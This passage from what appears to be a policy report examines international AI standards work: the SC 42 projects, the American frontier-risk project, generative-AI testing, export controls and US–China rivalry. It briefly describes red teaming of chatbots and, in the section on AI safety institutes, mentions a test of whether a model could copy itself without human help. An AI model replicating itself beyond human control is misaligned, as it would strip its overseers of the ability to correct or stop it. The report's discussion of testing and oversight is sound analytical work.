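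| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | SC 42 | Testing generative AI that works with text | None | Working draft, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | SC 42 | Risks of generative AI | CBRN weapons, hacking and loss of control, in the 2024 outline | Committee draft, May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC NP 26200 | SC 42 | Evaluating open language models | None | Vote closed in December 2025, result not public |
| EN 18228 | JTC 21, Europe | Risk management for the AI Act | Not clear | Draft for comment, May 2026 |

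### The American project on frontier risks

INCITS 594202x is the only project in the table that is entirely about frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, describes a framework that covers all of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI gives biological threats and advanced cybersecurity threats as examples of the risks.

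The American project starts from a particular kind of danger, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organisation to find its own risks, so the project should pass the first of the five tests for a frontier-risk norm. Whether it passes the other four depends on the text, and there appears to be no public draft, timetable or list of members. The "202x" in the project's number seems to be a placeholder for the year of publication, which would only mean that INCITS hopes to finish before 2030.

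Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI and runs CertientAI, promoted the work in the announcement alongside Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole was also due to moderate a session on it at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI also invited academics and civil society groups to join the drafting, but it is not known how many did.

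The Forum's members write the safety frameworks that such a standard would probably draw on. This gives them relevant experience and a reason to prefer a text that matches what they already do. A standard that copied their frameworks would still differ from them, because no single company could rewrite it. A company could still stop following it, unless a law or a customer required compliance.

ANSI does not mention SC 42 in its announcement. The INCITS committee on AI prepares the American position for SC 42, so it could easily propose the finished text there. In a September 2025 letter to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommended this route for the agency's draft on testing AI, so that testing practices would be compatible worldwide. If INCITS 594202x remains an American standard, China and Europe will have no vote on it and no particular reason to adopt it.

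### Singapore's project on testing generative AI

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is about assessing systems that answer written prompts with text, such as chatbots. It covers benchmarking, which scores a system against criteria fixed in advance, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. A benchmark for the electricity supplier's chatbot might contain 500 questions about tariffs with known answers. A red team might spend a day trying to make the chatbot reveal a stranger's address.

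Singapore promoted the project at SC 42's plenary meeting, which it hosted on 20–24 April 2026. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), a trade news report, says that more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended, including delegations from China and the United States. Members had already accepted the text as a project, though the report describes it as a proposal that the meeting was considering. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as an approved work item with a starting date of 12 September 2025. The vote count does not seem to be public. In June 2026, ISO still listed the project at the first step after registration, with a working group draft.

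The proposal reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* does not explicitly cover dangerous capabilities. It mentions invented answers, toxic content, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It also says that red teaming can uncover a system's "potential for misuse", but it does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. A developer could use the method to test whether a model helps with a biological weapon, but could also follow it without running that test.

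The scope also leaves out attacks that do not work through prompts, such as poisoning the training data. It covers only systems that turn text into text, so it would probably exclude an AI agent that operates other software, at least for the actions the agent takes.

The proposal also says the document will not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, which can affect the result of a test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A team that tries 100 prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while a team that tries 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. Both teams could follow the same standard, but the first would probably report finding no dangerous answers. The planned guidance on documentation could help if it leads testers to state how many prompts they tried.

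### Other projects in the committee and in Europe

SC 42 has plenty of other work. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 61 active projects, 17 of them added in the past year. The new subjects include AI incident reporting, which a frontier developer would need, and assessing the resilience of AI systems.

The plan also lists when the working groups expect to take up later subjects. WG 5, which China convenes, puts a "potential AGI related topic" more than five years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. But these roadmaps are a poor guide to what will happen. The same plan reserves the number 42119-8 for testing systems that keep learning, also more than five years away, although the committee had given that number to Singapore's project ten days before the plan's date. The committee can evidently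 take up a subject sooner when members want it to.

Another proposal would create a standard for evaluating large language models. The Serbian standards body, ISS, lists it in its catalogue as *ISO/IEC NP 26200*. The entry shows that voting ended on 9 December 2025, but not the result. The proposed scope includes testing methods, risk management and security. A longer version of the scope from ISS excludes proprietary models and concentrates on open, general-purpose ones. Under that wording, the standard would cover the open versions of Alibaba's Qwen but not Anthropic's Claude, so it would exclude many of the most capable models.

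ISO's June list of new work (ISO, 2026) appears to contain no new SC 42 work. Other committees had proposals involving AI, including one on registering AI models and one on a "personalized behaviour coach" that uses generative AI. None is about dangerous capabilities, though one month's list is weak evidence.

Europe's committee, JTC 21, is closer to finishing, but its main texts serve a different purpose. Its quality-management standard for the AI Act has been published as EN 18286:2026, and a draft on risk management went out for comment in May, according to BSI's *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026). The risk-management project was set up to support Article 9 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. BSI says the standard will include checklists of risk sources, harms and countermeasures that reflect the state of the art at the time of writing.

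The quality-management standard will give companies a presumption of conformity with the Act only once the European Commission has cited it, although IT Brief New Zealand reports that it already does. Both texts are for suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They are not designed for deciding whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release.

### Four obstacles in fifty interviews

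Roberts and Ziosi asked whether formal standards bodies are the right place for rules on advanced AI. They used fairness in large language models as their case study because it is complex but relatively mature. Their 50 interviewees included people who write standards, people in rival organisations and people who apply standards in companies and governments. They wanted this range because standards writers have an interest in more standards being written. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". An ISO research grant helped pay for the study.

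The interviewees credited ISO, IEC and the ITU with strong reputations, sound procedures and broad membership. They also described four obstacles.

**Adoption.** Most AI standards are used by few organisations. Industry groups and government institutes publish documents that do much the same job, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certification could encourage take-up, but a language model's certificate may soon lose its value because developers keep changing the model. Large customers can sometimes force their suppliers to obtain certificates, as big retailers do. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for general-purpose AI, whose customers are spread over many industries.

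Delegates have to argue on technical grounds, which is awkward when they disagree about values such as fairness. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate is a possible sign of discrimination. For example, if an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply, hiring fewer than 40 of every 100 women would be such a sign. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. An existing SC 42 report avoids the disagreement about fairness by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy.

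Civil society, small companies and poorer countries are underrepresented in standards work because it requires so much time and money. One interviewee thought that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some large technology companies also place experts in several national committees at once.

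Some large developers are not interested. Interviewees said that OpenAI, among others, was largely absent. Its chatbots work without an ISO standard, and it had no tradition of standards work. OpenAI and similar companies have put their effort into newer, faster organisations.

Interviewees thought that taking 18 to 36 months to write a standard was too slow for many problems with language models. Researchers understand bias well in systems that classify people or things, but they agree much less about what fairness means for a system that writes text, so committees have no consensus to turn into a standard. Wider participation slows the work further, because newcomers reopen questions that the others had nearly settled.

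Roberts and Ziosi consider three responses. Newer organisations could replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet standards. They reject this because safety standards need outside pressure to be adopted, and governments and certifiers already know how to work with ISO. The formal bodies could instead make more use of their faster procedures, but they consider these still too slow and more open to capture by companies. They prefer a third response, in which the formal bodies would write higher-level rules on well-established problems, which they call the "trailing edge". Industry groups and AI safety institutes would work with the formal bodies and write the detailed technical specifications for the leading edge.

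### Standards timetables and model releases

SC 42's record supports the interviewees' complaint about speed. Members accepted TS 12791, on unwanted bias, as a project in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the text was ready 32 months later, it still dealt with systems that classify things or predict numbers. Roberts and Ziosi question how well it applies to language models.

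Work that started after ChatGPT's release has not been much quicker. A resolution by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a 36-month timetable for adding basic generative AI concepts to the committee's framework for machine-learning systems. It scheduled publication of this amendment for 26 October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. A ballot to start a standard on the quality of generative AI's output opened on 11 November 2024, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC NP 25590*. ISO listed that standard as a committee draft in June 2026, 19 months later, and two more ballots normally follow that stage.

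OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. It began to roll out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AFP reported. If the committee had accepted a project on the day o1 came out, an 18-month timetable would have ended in June 2026, after GPT-5 appeared. A 36-month timetable would end in December 2027, after both GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra appeared.

The committee also has a backlog. It published eight documents in the year to September 2025 and has 61 active projects. Its output should rise, because many of the projects are new and were never due in 2025, but to finish them all within three years it would have to publish about 20 documents a year, more than double the 2025 rate.

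Some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others, so a standard that takes years to write may still be useful when it appears. In the example of the certified developer, volunteers solved written problems about biological weapons. Within three years, the problems might leak into a model's training data, or an AI agent might do the planning without a volunteer. A standard that contained those problems would then be useless, but one that required developers to measure before each release how much closer a model brings a novice to a weapon would still make sense.

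New dangers are harder to plan for. In its 2025 report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum says that frontier frameworks have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. A committee that fixed its list of dangers in 2026 could miss one that appears in 2028. The committee can revise the standard at any time, but a revision needs new drafts and ballots, while a developer can add a danger to its own framework in weeks.

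### Faster routes

Under the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) procedure, an outside organisation writes a document and submits it for approval as an ISO/IEC text. The adoption process that replaced the fast track works similarly for finished documents. SC 42 could use these routes for a frontier AI document that INCITS or an industry group had already finished.

This saves the committee from redrafting the text, but somebody still has to write the first draft. If the text then went through the usual enquiry and approval ballots, voting alone would take 18 weeks. That is short compared with three years, and most of the delay would be at INCITS, whose timetable is unknown.

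Starting from a finished text saves time, but it gives experts from other countries less influence. During normal drafting they can change the text while that is still easy, whereas with a finished text they can mostly only comment on it or vote against it. If American frontier developers had written most of it, Roberts and Ziosi's worry about capture would apply directly. Chinese and European experts would also have had no part in choosing which dangers to cover or which tests to use, although their companies might have to follow the result.

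NIST's "zero drafts" speed up a stage before balloting. The agency writes a preliminary draft, collects comments from anyone interested, and offers the result to standards bodies as a starting point. People who cannot spend years in a committee can influence the text by submitting one comment. Because first drafts tend to shape the final wording, an early comment might matter more than a late one on a committee draft. The balloting process stays the same, though, and some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that anything less than full participation would not give them real influence.

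In its letter, the Frontier Model Forum commented on one of these drafts, an outline for a standard on testing AI, and asked NIST to add an appendix for advanced general-purpose AI. It compared such models with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-ray images. The program has one kind of input and a few possible outputs, so its developers can list in advance what might go wrong, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model.

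The Forum also made requests about the standard as a whole. It said testers should often measure marginal risk against other available tools, including ones that do not use AI. Tests for biological dangers should involve people such as virologists with laboratory experience, because AI researchers may not recognise a plausible route to misuse. The standard should also treat a model separately from the finished system, because the system's added safeguards can change test results.

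With the appendix and these changes, the draft would be closer to a frontier-risk norm than TS 42119-8 is. But it was still an outline in September 2025, and there seems to be no public record of it reaching SC 42.

### Whether frontier practice is settled

Roberts and Ziosi advise formal bodies not to write standards that target specific emerging risks, but INCITS 594202x is meant to be such a standard. Their example is fairness, which they warn does not represent every subject, so their advice may apply less well to severe dangers.

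Two of their four obstacles look smaller here. Values may matter less if, as the Forum argues, governments broadly agree about extreme risks. The absence of frontier developers may be less of a problem for the American project, since OpenAI belongs to the Forum that supports it, but membership does not show that OpenAI's staff help write the text. Adoption remains uncertain, and speed is a greater problem than it was for fairness because the tests have to keep up with the newest models.

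The Frontier Model Forum and its members have an interest in describing frontier practice as settled. In an early report in its series on frameworks, the Forum reported a "growing industry consensus" and counted 12 major developers that had published a framework. It acknowledged, though, that best practices were still evolving in some areas. Developers who agree on having thresholds still define and justify them differently.

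There is therefore more agreement on the form of a framework than on its contents. A standard could require developers to name certain dangers, set thresholds before training ends, test before release and record their decisions. It could leave test methods and exact threshold levels to documents that experts can update quickly. This is close to the division of labour Roberts and Ziosi recommend, except that the formal standards body would deal with frontier risks.

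A standard that required developers to state a threshold for biological weapons, but let them choose it, would share a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001. A company could set the threshold so high that no model would reach it. This would be harder to do unnoticed than under ISO/IEC 42001, because competitors or governments could compare the company's threshold with others. But the standard would limit what a company may release only if somebody outside the company could reject the threshold.

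### A role for AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed that they help develop international standards, because they have technical staff, contacts with each other and the authority to bring domestic companies and researchers together. When the paper appeared, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had such institutes, and the EU's AI Office did similar work.

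The paper compares three groups of countries that could work together. It scores each for responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise standards), legitimacy and expertise.

| Group | Includes China | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 | No | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
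| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Yes | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42 | Yes | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers |

China had no official safety institute at the time. The paper suggests the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as possible counterparts. It says American suspicion would probably be the main barrier to a group that includes China, and that China might be reluctant to join a forum made up mostly of America's partners. An arrangement between one American and one Chinese institute might avoid the second problem.

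The low score for SC 42's expertise is debatable. The paper bases it on the fact that the committee's members are general standards organisations, but the people who draft the texts often come from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The committee may lack experience of testing models for severe dangers. The institutes could help with this, though they would have to work through their national standards bodies.

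The paper assigns safety thresholds to the group without China, on the grounds that thresholds depend on shared values and a similar appetite for risk. The groups would work in parallel, and the group without China could later submit its texts to SC 42, where China could comment and vote on thresholds that others had chosen. If governments see biological weapons in much the same way, China could help set at least the threshold for those weapons from the start. The paper does not discuss whether some thresholds are easier to agree on than others.

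Part of the proposal has since happened. Singapore's project cites joint tests that the network of institutes ran in November 2024 and February 2025, and a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute. The institutes' methods have therefore reached a committee in which China votes, although in 2025 Roberts and Ziosi still found the links between institutes and standards bodies weak.

The project takes the institutes' general methods but not their tests for severe dangers. For example, the proposal does not mention RepliBench, a published test from Britain's institute that measures whether a model could copy itself without human help. Weapons tests would also be hard to put in an ISO standard, because anyone can buy the standard, and questions precise enough for two laboratories to get the same result might show a malicious reader what to ask. The institutes would probably have to keep the questions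 private and let the standard refer to them.

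## Does rivalry between governments weaken the shared committees?

SC 42 can spread safety rules between countries only if American, Chinese and European experts keep attending its meetings. So far they have, although their governments restrict trade in chips and increasingly treat standards as an area of competition.

### Attendance since 2024

ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee, lists delegations from 27 participating countries at its plenary in Chengdu, China, in November 2025. The countries included the United States, China, Russia, Iran and seven EU members, and the European Commission sent a liaison. ANSI ran the secretariat, as it does at every JTC 1 plenary, so American staff managed a meeting in China that Russian delegates attended, more than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine.

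The number of participating countries has barely changed. ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 28 in Darwin, Australia, in May 2024, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 in São Paulo, Brazil, in May 2026. China, Russia and the United States were on both lists. Belarus and Iran were missing in São Paulo, but so were Lebanon, Norway and Zimbabwe, so distance or cost may explain the absences as well as politics does.

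SC 42's plenaries remain well attended. Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 experts at the October 2025 plenary, and over 250 came to the one in Singapore the following April. Chinese, American, British, German and French delegates attended the Singapore meeting, according to InDiplomacy (2026), and ANSI helped organise a training workshop alongside it.

SC 42's latest plenary was probably in Montreal on 26–30 October 2026. The Iranian report *مشارکت پژوهشگاه ارتباطات در تدوین استانداردهای جهانی هوش مصنوعی*, from Mehr News Agency, describes meetings there of "the international AI standards committee". It doesn't name SC 42, but the date fits the committee's usual April and October meetings. A research institute under Iran's communications ministry led the Iranian team, and its head said the team would push to include Iran's technical views in the drafts. Some of the team may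 have joined by video, but Canada and Iran would still struggle to arrange such contact directly, since Canada broke off diplomatic relations in 2012.

A finished standard is better evidence that countries can work together than a list of delegations. Japan, the United States and Britain had questioned the scope of the subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces in Chengdu, but ISO published a reference architecture for these devices within a year. Chinese experts led the project, and experts from the United States, Britain, India, Korea and Italy helped to write it, according to Global Times' *China achieves breakthrough in international standards for brain-computer interfaces*. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has reason to stress how many countries took part, but the list of countries fits the committee's open membership.

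### What American policy asks of delegates

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It says that several of these bodies have proposed burdensome rules for AI, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It instructs the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. In June 2025, the Commerce Department had told its AI testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

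Both documents tell Americans to stay in the committees and win there. This keeps Americans attending but changes their purpose in doing so. The previous administration's 2023 standards strategy called "good-faith engagement on the technical merits" the lifeblood of standards organisations, as the United States Studies Centre notes. But it also called for standards to "reflect our values", as did the EU's and Australia's strategies. In 2023 the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) said that "shared democratic values" should influence standards for critical technologies. The Centre sees a marked shift from the earlier Western habit of leaving standards to companies.

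The effect on SC 42 is hard to establish. ANSI is a private body, and most of the American experts work for companies that the government can't instruct. The Centre also warns against drawing strong conclusions from strategies. The EU and the United States set up a mechanism for sharing information on standards, which some observers described as little more than an agreement to exchange emails. In Versailles in October 2024, well before the Action Plan, American delegates objected to four of the six new proposals, so later objections would not by themselves show that the plan had changed anything.

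### Export controls in the meeting room

American export law has had a more direct effect on standards work. Under that law, an American who explains controlled technology to a foreign company is exporting it, even in a committee meeting. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Published information is exempt, but much of what experts say in a working group is unpublished.

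The US Commerce Department at first allowed some work with Huawei on 5G standards under a temporary licence. It withdrew that permission within months, and many American companies became unsure what their engineers could say in front of Huawei's. Some kept quiet or stayed away, which made it easier for Huawei to argue for its own designs. The export controls were weakening America's position in the committees where it wanted to lead.

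The Commerce Department's answer was an exemption:

- In June 2020 it allowed Americans to release certain technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence, if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard in a recognised standards body.
- In September 2022 it extended the exemption to everyone on the Entity List, and to some software.
- In July 2024 it revised the terms again.

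The 2022 change mattered for AI because the original exemption did not cover SenseTime and iFlytek. Both companies had been on the list since October 2019, and both were at the Beijing symposium of April 2026. The department described the 2020 rule as a way to let American industry participate fully in standards work and argue for its own technology.

The exemption covers mainly technology under the lightest controls. That is enough for nearly everything SC 42 does, because discussing how a company should record its risk assessments, for example, involves no controlled technology. It might not be enough for a frontier standard, because a detailed test of whether a model helps produce a dangerous pathogen could contain technology that the United States controls to prevent biological weapons. American experts would then need a licence to discuss the test with a listed company, and probably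 with many companies that are not listed. This is another reason to keep test questions out of the standard itself.

Uncertainty about the rules can make people hold back more than the rules require. In December 2024, after all three changes, the United States Studies Centre was still asking governments to tell experts more clearly what they may discuss when a technology has both civilian and military uses.

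### China's plan for AI governance

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. It proposes that countries speed up the development of technical standards on safety, industry and ethics through the existing organisations ISO, IEC and the ITU. It also calls for national standards systems to become compatible and mutually recognised. None of these proposals threatens SC 42, and almost any country could endorse them.

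On the same day, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai suggested as its headquarters. Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Korea in November 2025, when it was still a proposal. Such an organisation could draw governments' attention away from the committees without writing any standards, for instance by endorsing some texts and ignoring others. But the plan assigns the writing of standards to the older bodies.

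### The choice between the ITU and ISO/IEC

Unlike ISO and IEC, the ITU has governments as its members. Companies can join its work, but they can't vote on its leaders or on disputes between states. Moving a subject from ISO or IEC to the ITU therefore changes who speaks for a country. According to Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, China's industry ministry represents it in the ITU, while SAC does so in ISO and IEC. Both are state bodies. For the United States, the move replaces ANSI and the companies behind it with the State Department, which is one reason American companies prefer ISO and IEC.

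The ITU also suits governments of poorer countries. It has 194 member states, it publishes most of its standards free of charge, and a ministry with few engineers can follow its recommendations without hiring its own experts. A state that wants its approach adopted in Africa or South-East Asia therefore has good reason to start at the ITU.

China has used the ITU heavily for telecommunications. Clingendael reports that Chinese companies submitted 830 technical specifications on wired communications in 2019, more than the next three countries together. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese official, led the ITU from 2015 to 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded him. In September 2024 the ITU approved three Chinese proposals on 6G for further study. However, Clingendael notes that engineers write the main mobile standards in 3GPP, an industry partnership, and that ITU approval mostly gives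 those standards official standing.

The division of labour on AI is fairly clear. The ITU deals with AI inside telecoms networks and with audio, images and video, which is why Chinese companies proposed facial recognition standards there. SC 42 covers AI in general, including risk, management systems and testing. Their work overlaps in places, such as labelling AI-generated media, so the organisations keep in touch. ITU representatives attended the plenaries in Chengdu and São Paulo, and in December 2025 the ITU, ISO and IEC held a joint AI standards summit in Korea, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia.

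On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, an official at the market regulator to which SAC belongs, announced that China was leading 78 international AI standards in ISO and IEC, as Wang (2026) reported for the state news agency in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*. Twenty-nine cover general subjects and 49 cover particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. If China were moving its AI work to the ITU, where it is strongest, its officials would probably highlight its successes there instead.

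A year earlier, SESEC listed eleven Chinese-led texts in SC 42. Some may have been added since, but the 29 general standards probably also include work in other committees, so the total is a poor guide to China's weight in SC 42. According to Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, the same officials said that an EU institution had accepted one of the eleven, the standard on a process for data quality, as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, overstated this as the EU adopting a standard developed under Chinese leadership. Adoption alone would not give the text legal effect under the AI Act.

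### A closed loop and standards for export

Rivalry could also weaken the committees if countries kept attending but built their products to separate rules. In December 2025, Yang Lei of CESI described a "closed loop" of domestic chips, models and tests, which suggests a move toward separate rules.

China is some way from closing this loop. According to SESEC, Yang said in the same talk that China's general-purpose models still relied largely on high-quality foreign datasets because good Chinese data was scarce. Chip experts called their technology immature, and their working groups were writing guidance to make different Chinese chips work together. Foreign companies play a small part in writing the domestic standards, and Siemens was the only one to help draft the first two parts of China's standards on large models.

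Separate rules do little harm to management standards, because an exporter can reuse the same records under each set of rules. They matter more where machines have to connect. China is drafting seven guidance documents on how AI agents connect, on topics including identity codes, how agents find each other and how they use outside tools. If a German shop's purchasing agent tries to order from a Chinese supplier's agent, and each recognises only identity codes from its own country's scheme, the order fails until somebody builds a translator. A weakness in that translator could let a fraudulent agent through. The shop may also be unable to trace who authorised a payment, because its records may cover only the German side of the transaction.

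China also exports its national standards. By November 2026 it had issued 15 national AI standards in foreign languages, including English and Lao, and was translating 78 into 12 languages. These are different texts from the international standards it says it leads, although the number is the same. Sun said that domestic and international standards should remain compatible. A translation can serve that aim by helping foreign experts read a Chinese text before they vote on something similar. It can also give a buyer in Laos a Chinese standard to use instead of the international one.

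Clingendael sees the first purpose as more important. It reports that by September 2019 China had signed 90 standards cooperation agreements with 52 countries and regions as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad. The agreements are bilateral and cover particular sectors, so they do not form a rival system. According to Clingendael, a partner that lacks the capacity to write its own standards adopts Chinese ones, becomes used to products that follow them, and is then more likely to support Chinese standards in ISO, IEC or the ITU, which would let China change these bodies from within.

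That is plausible, but the figures are from 2019 and cover standards of every kind, so they are weak evidence about AI. SC 42's voting rules also limit the benefit. If all forty participating members voted, China would need 26 partners to pass a technical specification, and many Belt and Road countries have not joined the committee. Clingendael adds that China sometimes persuades others to follow its vote. Coordinating votes is officially forbidden, but European practitioners told Clingendael's researchers that it happens. Votes aren't published, so outsiders can't check this for any AI standard.

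### Talks between governments

Diplomats have also taken up AI dangers outside the standards committees. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announced results don't appear to include standards. But an incident channel needs shared definitions, which standards supply, because two governments that define "incident" differently will report different events.

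Company leaders have been more explicit. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common international standards for measuring frontier AI's capabilities and assessing its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states evaluate frontier models. As reported, neither man named a body to write the rules.

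Governments disagree even on whether to have rules. At the UN that week, twenty countries, including Canada, called for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). SC 42 allows three years for one standard.

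A French-led declaration the same month comes closest to the committee's own subject. Its first supporters included Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They agreed to work on a common framework for managing risk and a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format that would let people compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* A Canadian law professor quoted in the article expects little from the declaration because it is voluntary. Writing a common format is the kind of work SC 42 does, but these governments and frontier developers have started it outside the committee. The first supporters named in the article include neither the United States nor China.

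### Why the committees have lasted

The committees may have survived because governments see too little at stake in them to interfere. The São Paulo plenary fits this explanation well. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), its main decisions concerned a survey on future work, a technical report on software that uses fewer resources, and several coordination groups. SC 42's management and risk standards leave each company to set its own limits, so no government loses much by accepting them.

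This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the subjects matter a great deal to defence ministries. In Chengdu, JTC 1 agreed to publish trend reports on neuromorphic computing and on uncrewed systems, which include drones. SESEC says Chinese experts led both reports. JTC 1 also authorised a workshop on future standards for uncrewed systems. And the United States wouldn't have changed its export rules three times for meetings it considered trivial.

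The other explanation is that companies need common rules and make sure their governments allow them. The export exemption is the best evidence, since the Commerce Department gave up part of a control on Huawei so that American companies could argue their case in standards committees. China's exporters want a standard their foreign customers accept. Altman's appeal for shared measurements also supports this explanation, although OpenAI has had little to do with ISO so far, and asking for common standards at the UN commits a company to nothing.

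Commercial need does not always produce a shared standard, either. Companies have an unusually strong interest in AI agents that can work together across borders, yet China is writing its own guidance on how agents connect. Its engineers may simply want guidance quickly and plan to reconcile it with foreign protocols later.

The two explanations are compatible if companies have a reason to meet and governments let them because the stakes are low. The export exemption fits this account, since it lets companies talk to each other as long as the technology is not very sensitive. A capability threshold for biological weapons would test whether this holds when the stakes are higher. Developers could gain from having the same limit as their competitors, but their governments would have to let them discuss dangerous abilities in detail with engineers from a rival country. The American project on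 frontier risks, INCITS 594202x, may be the first test if ANSI offers the finished text to SC 42.
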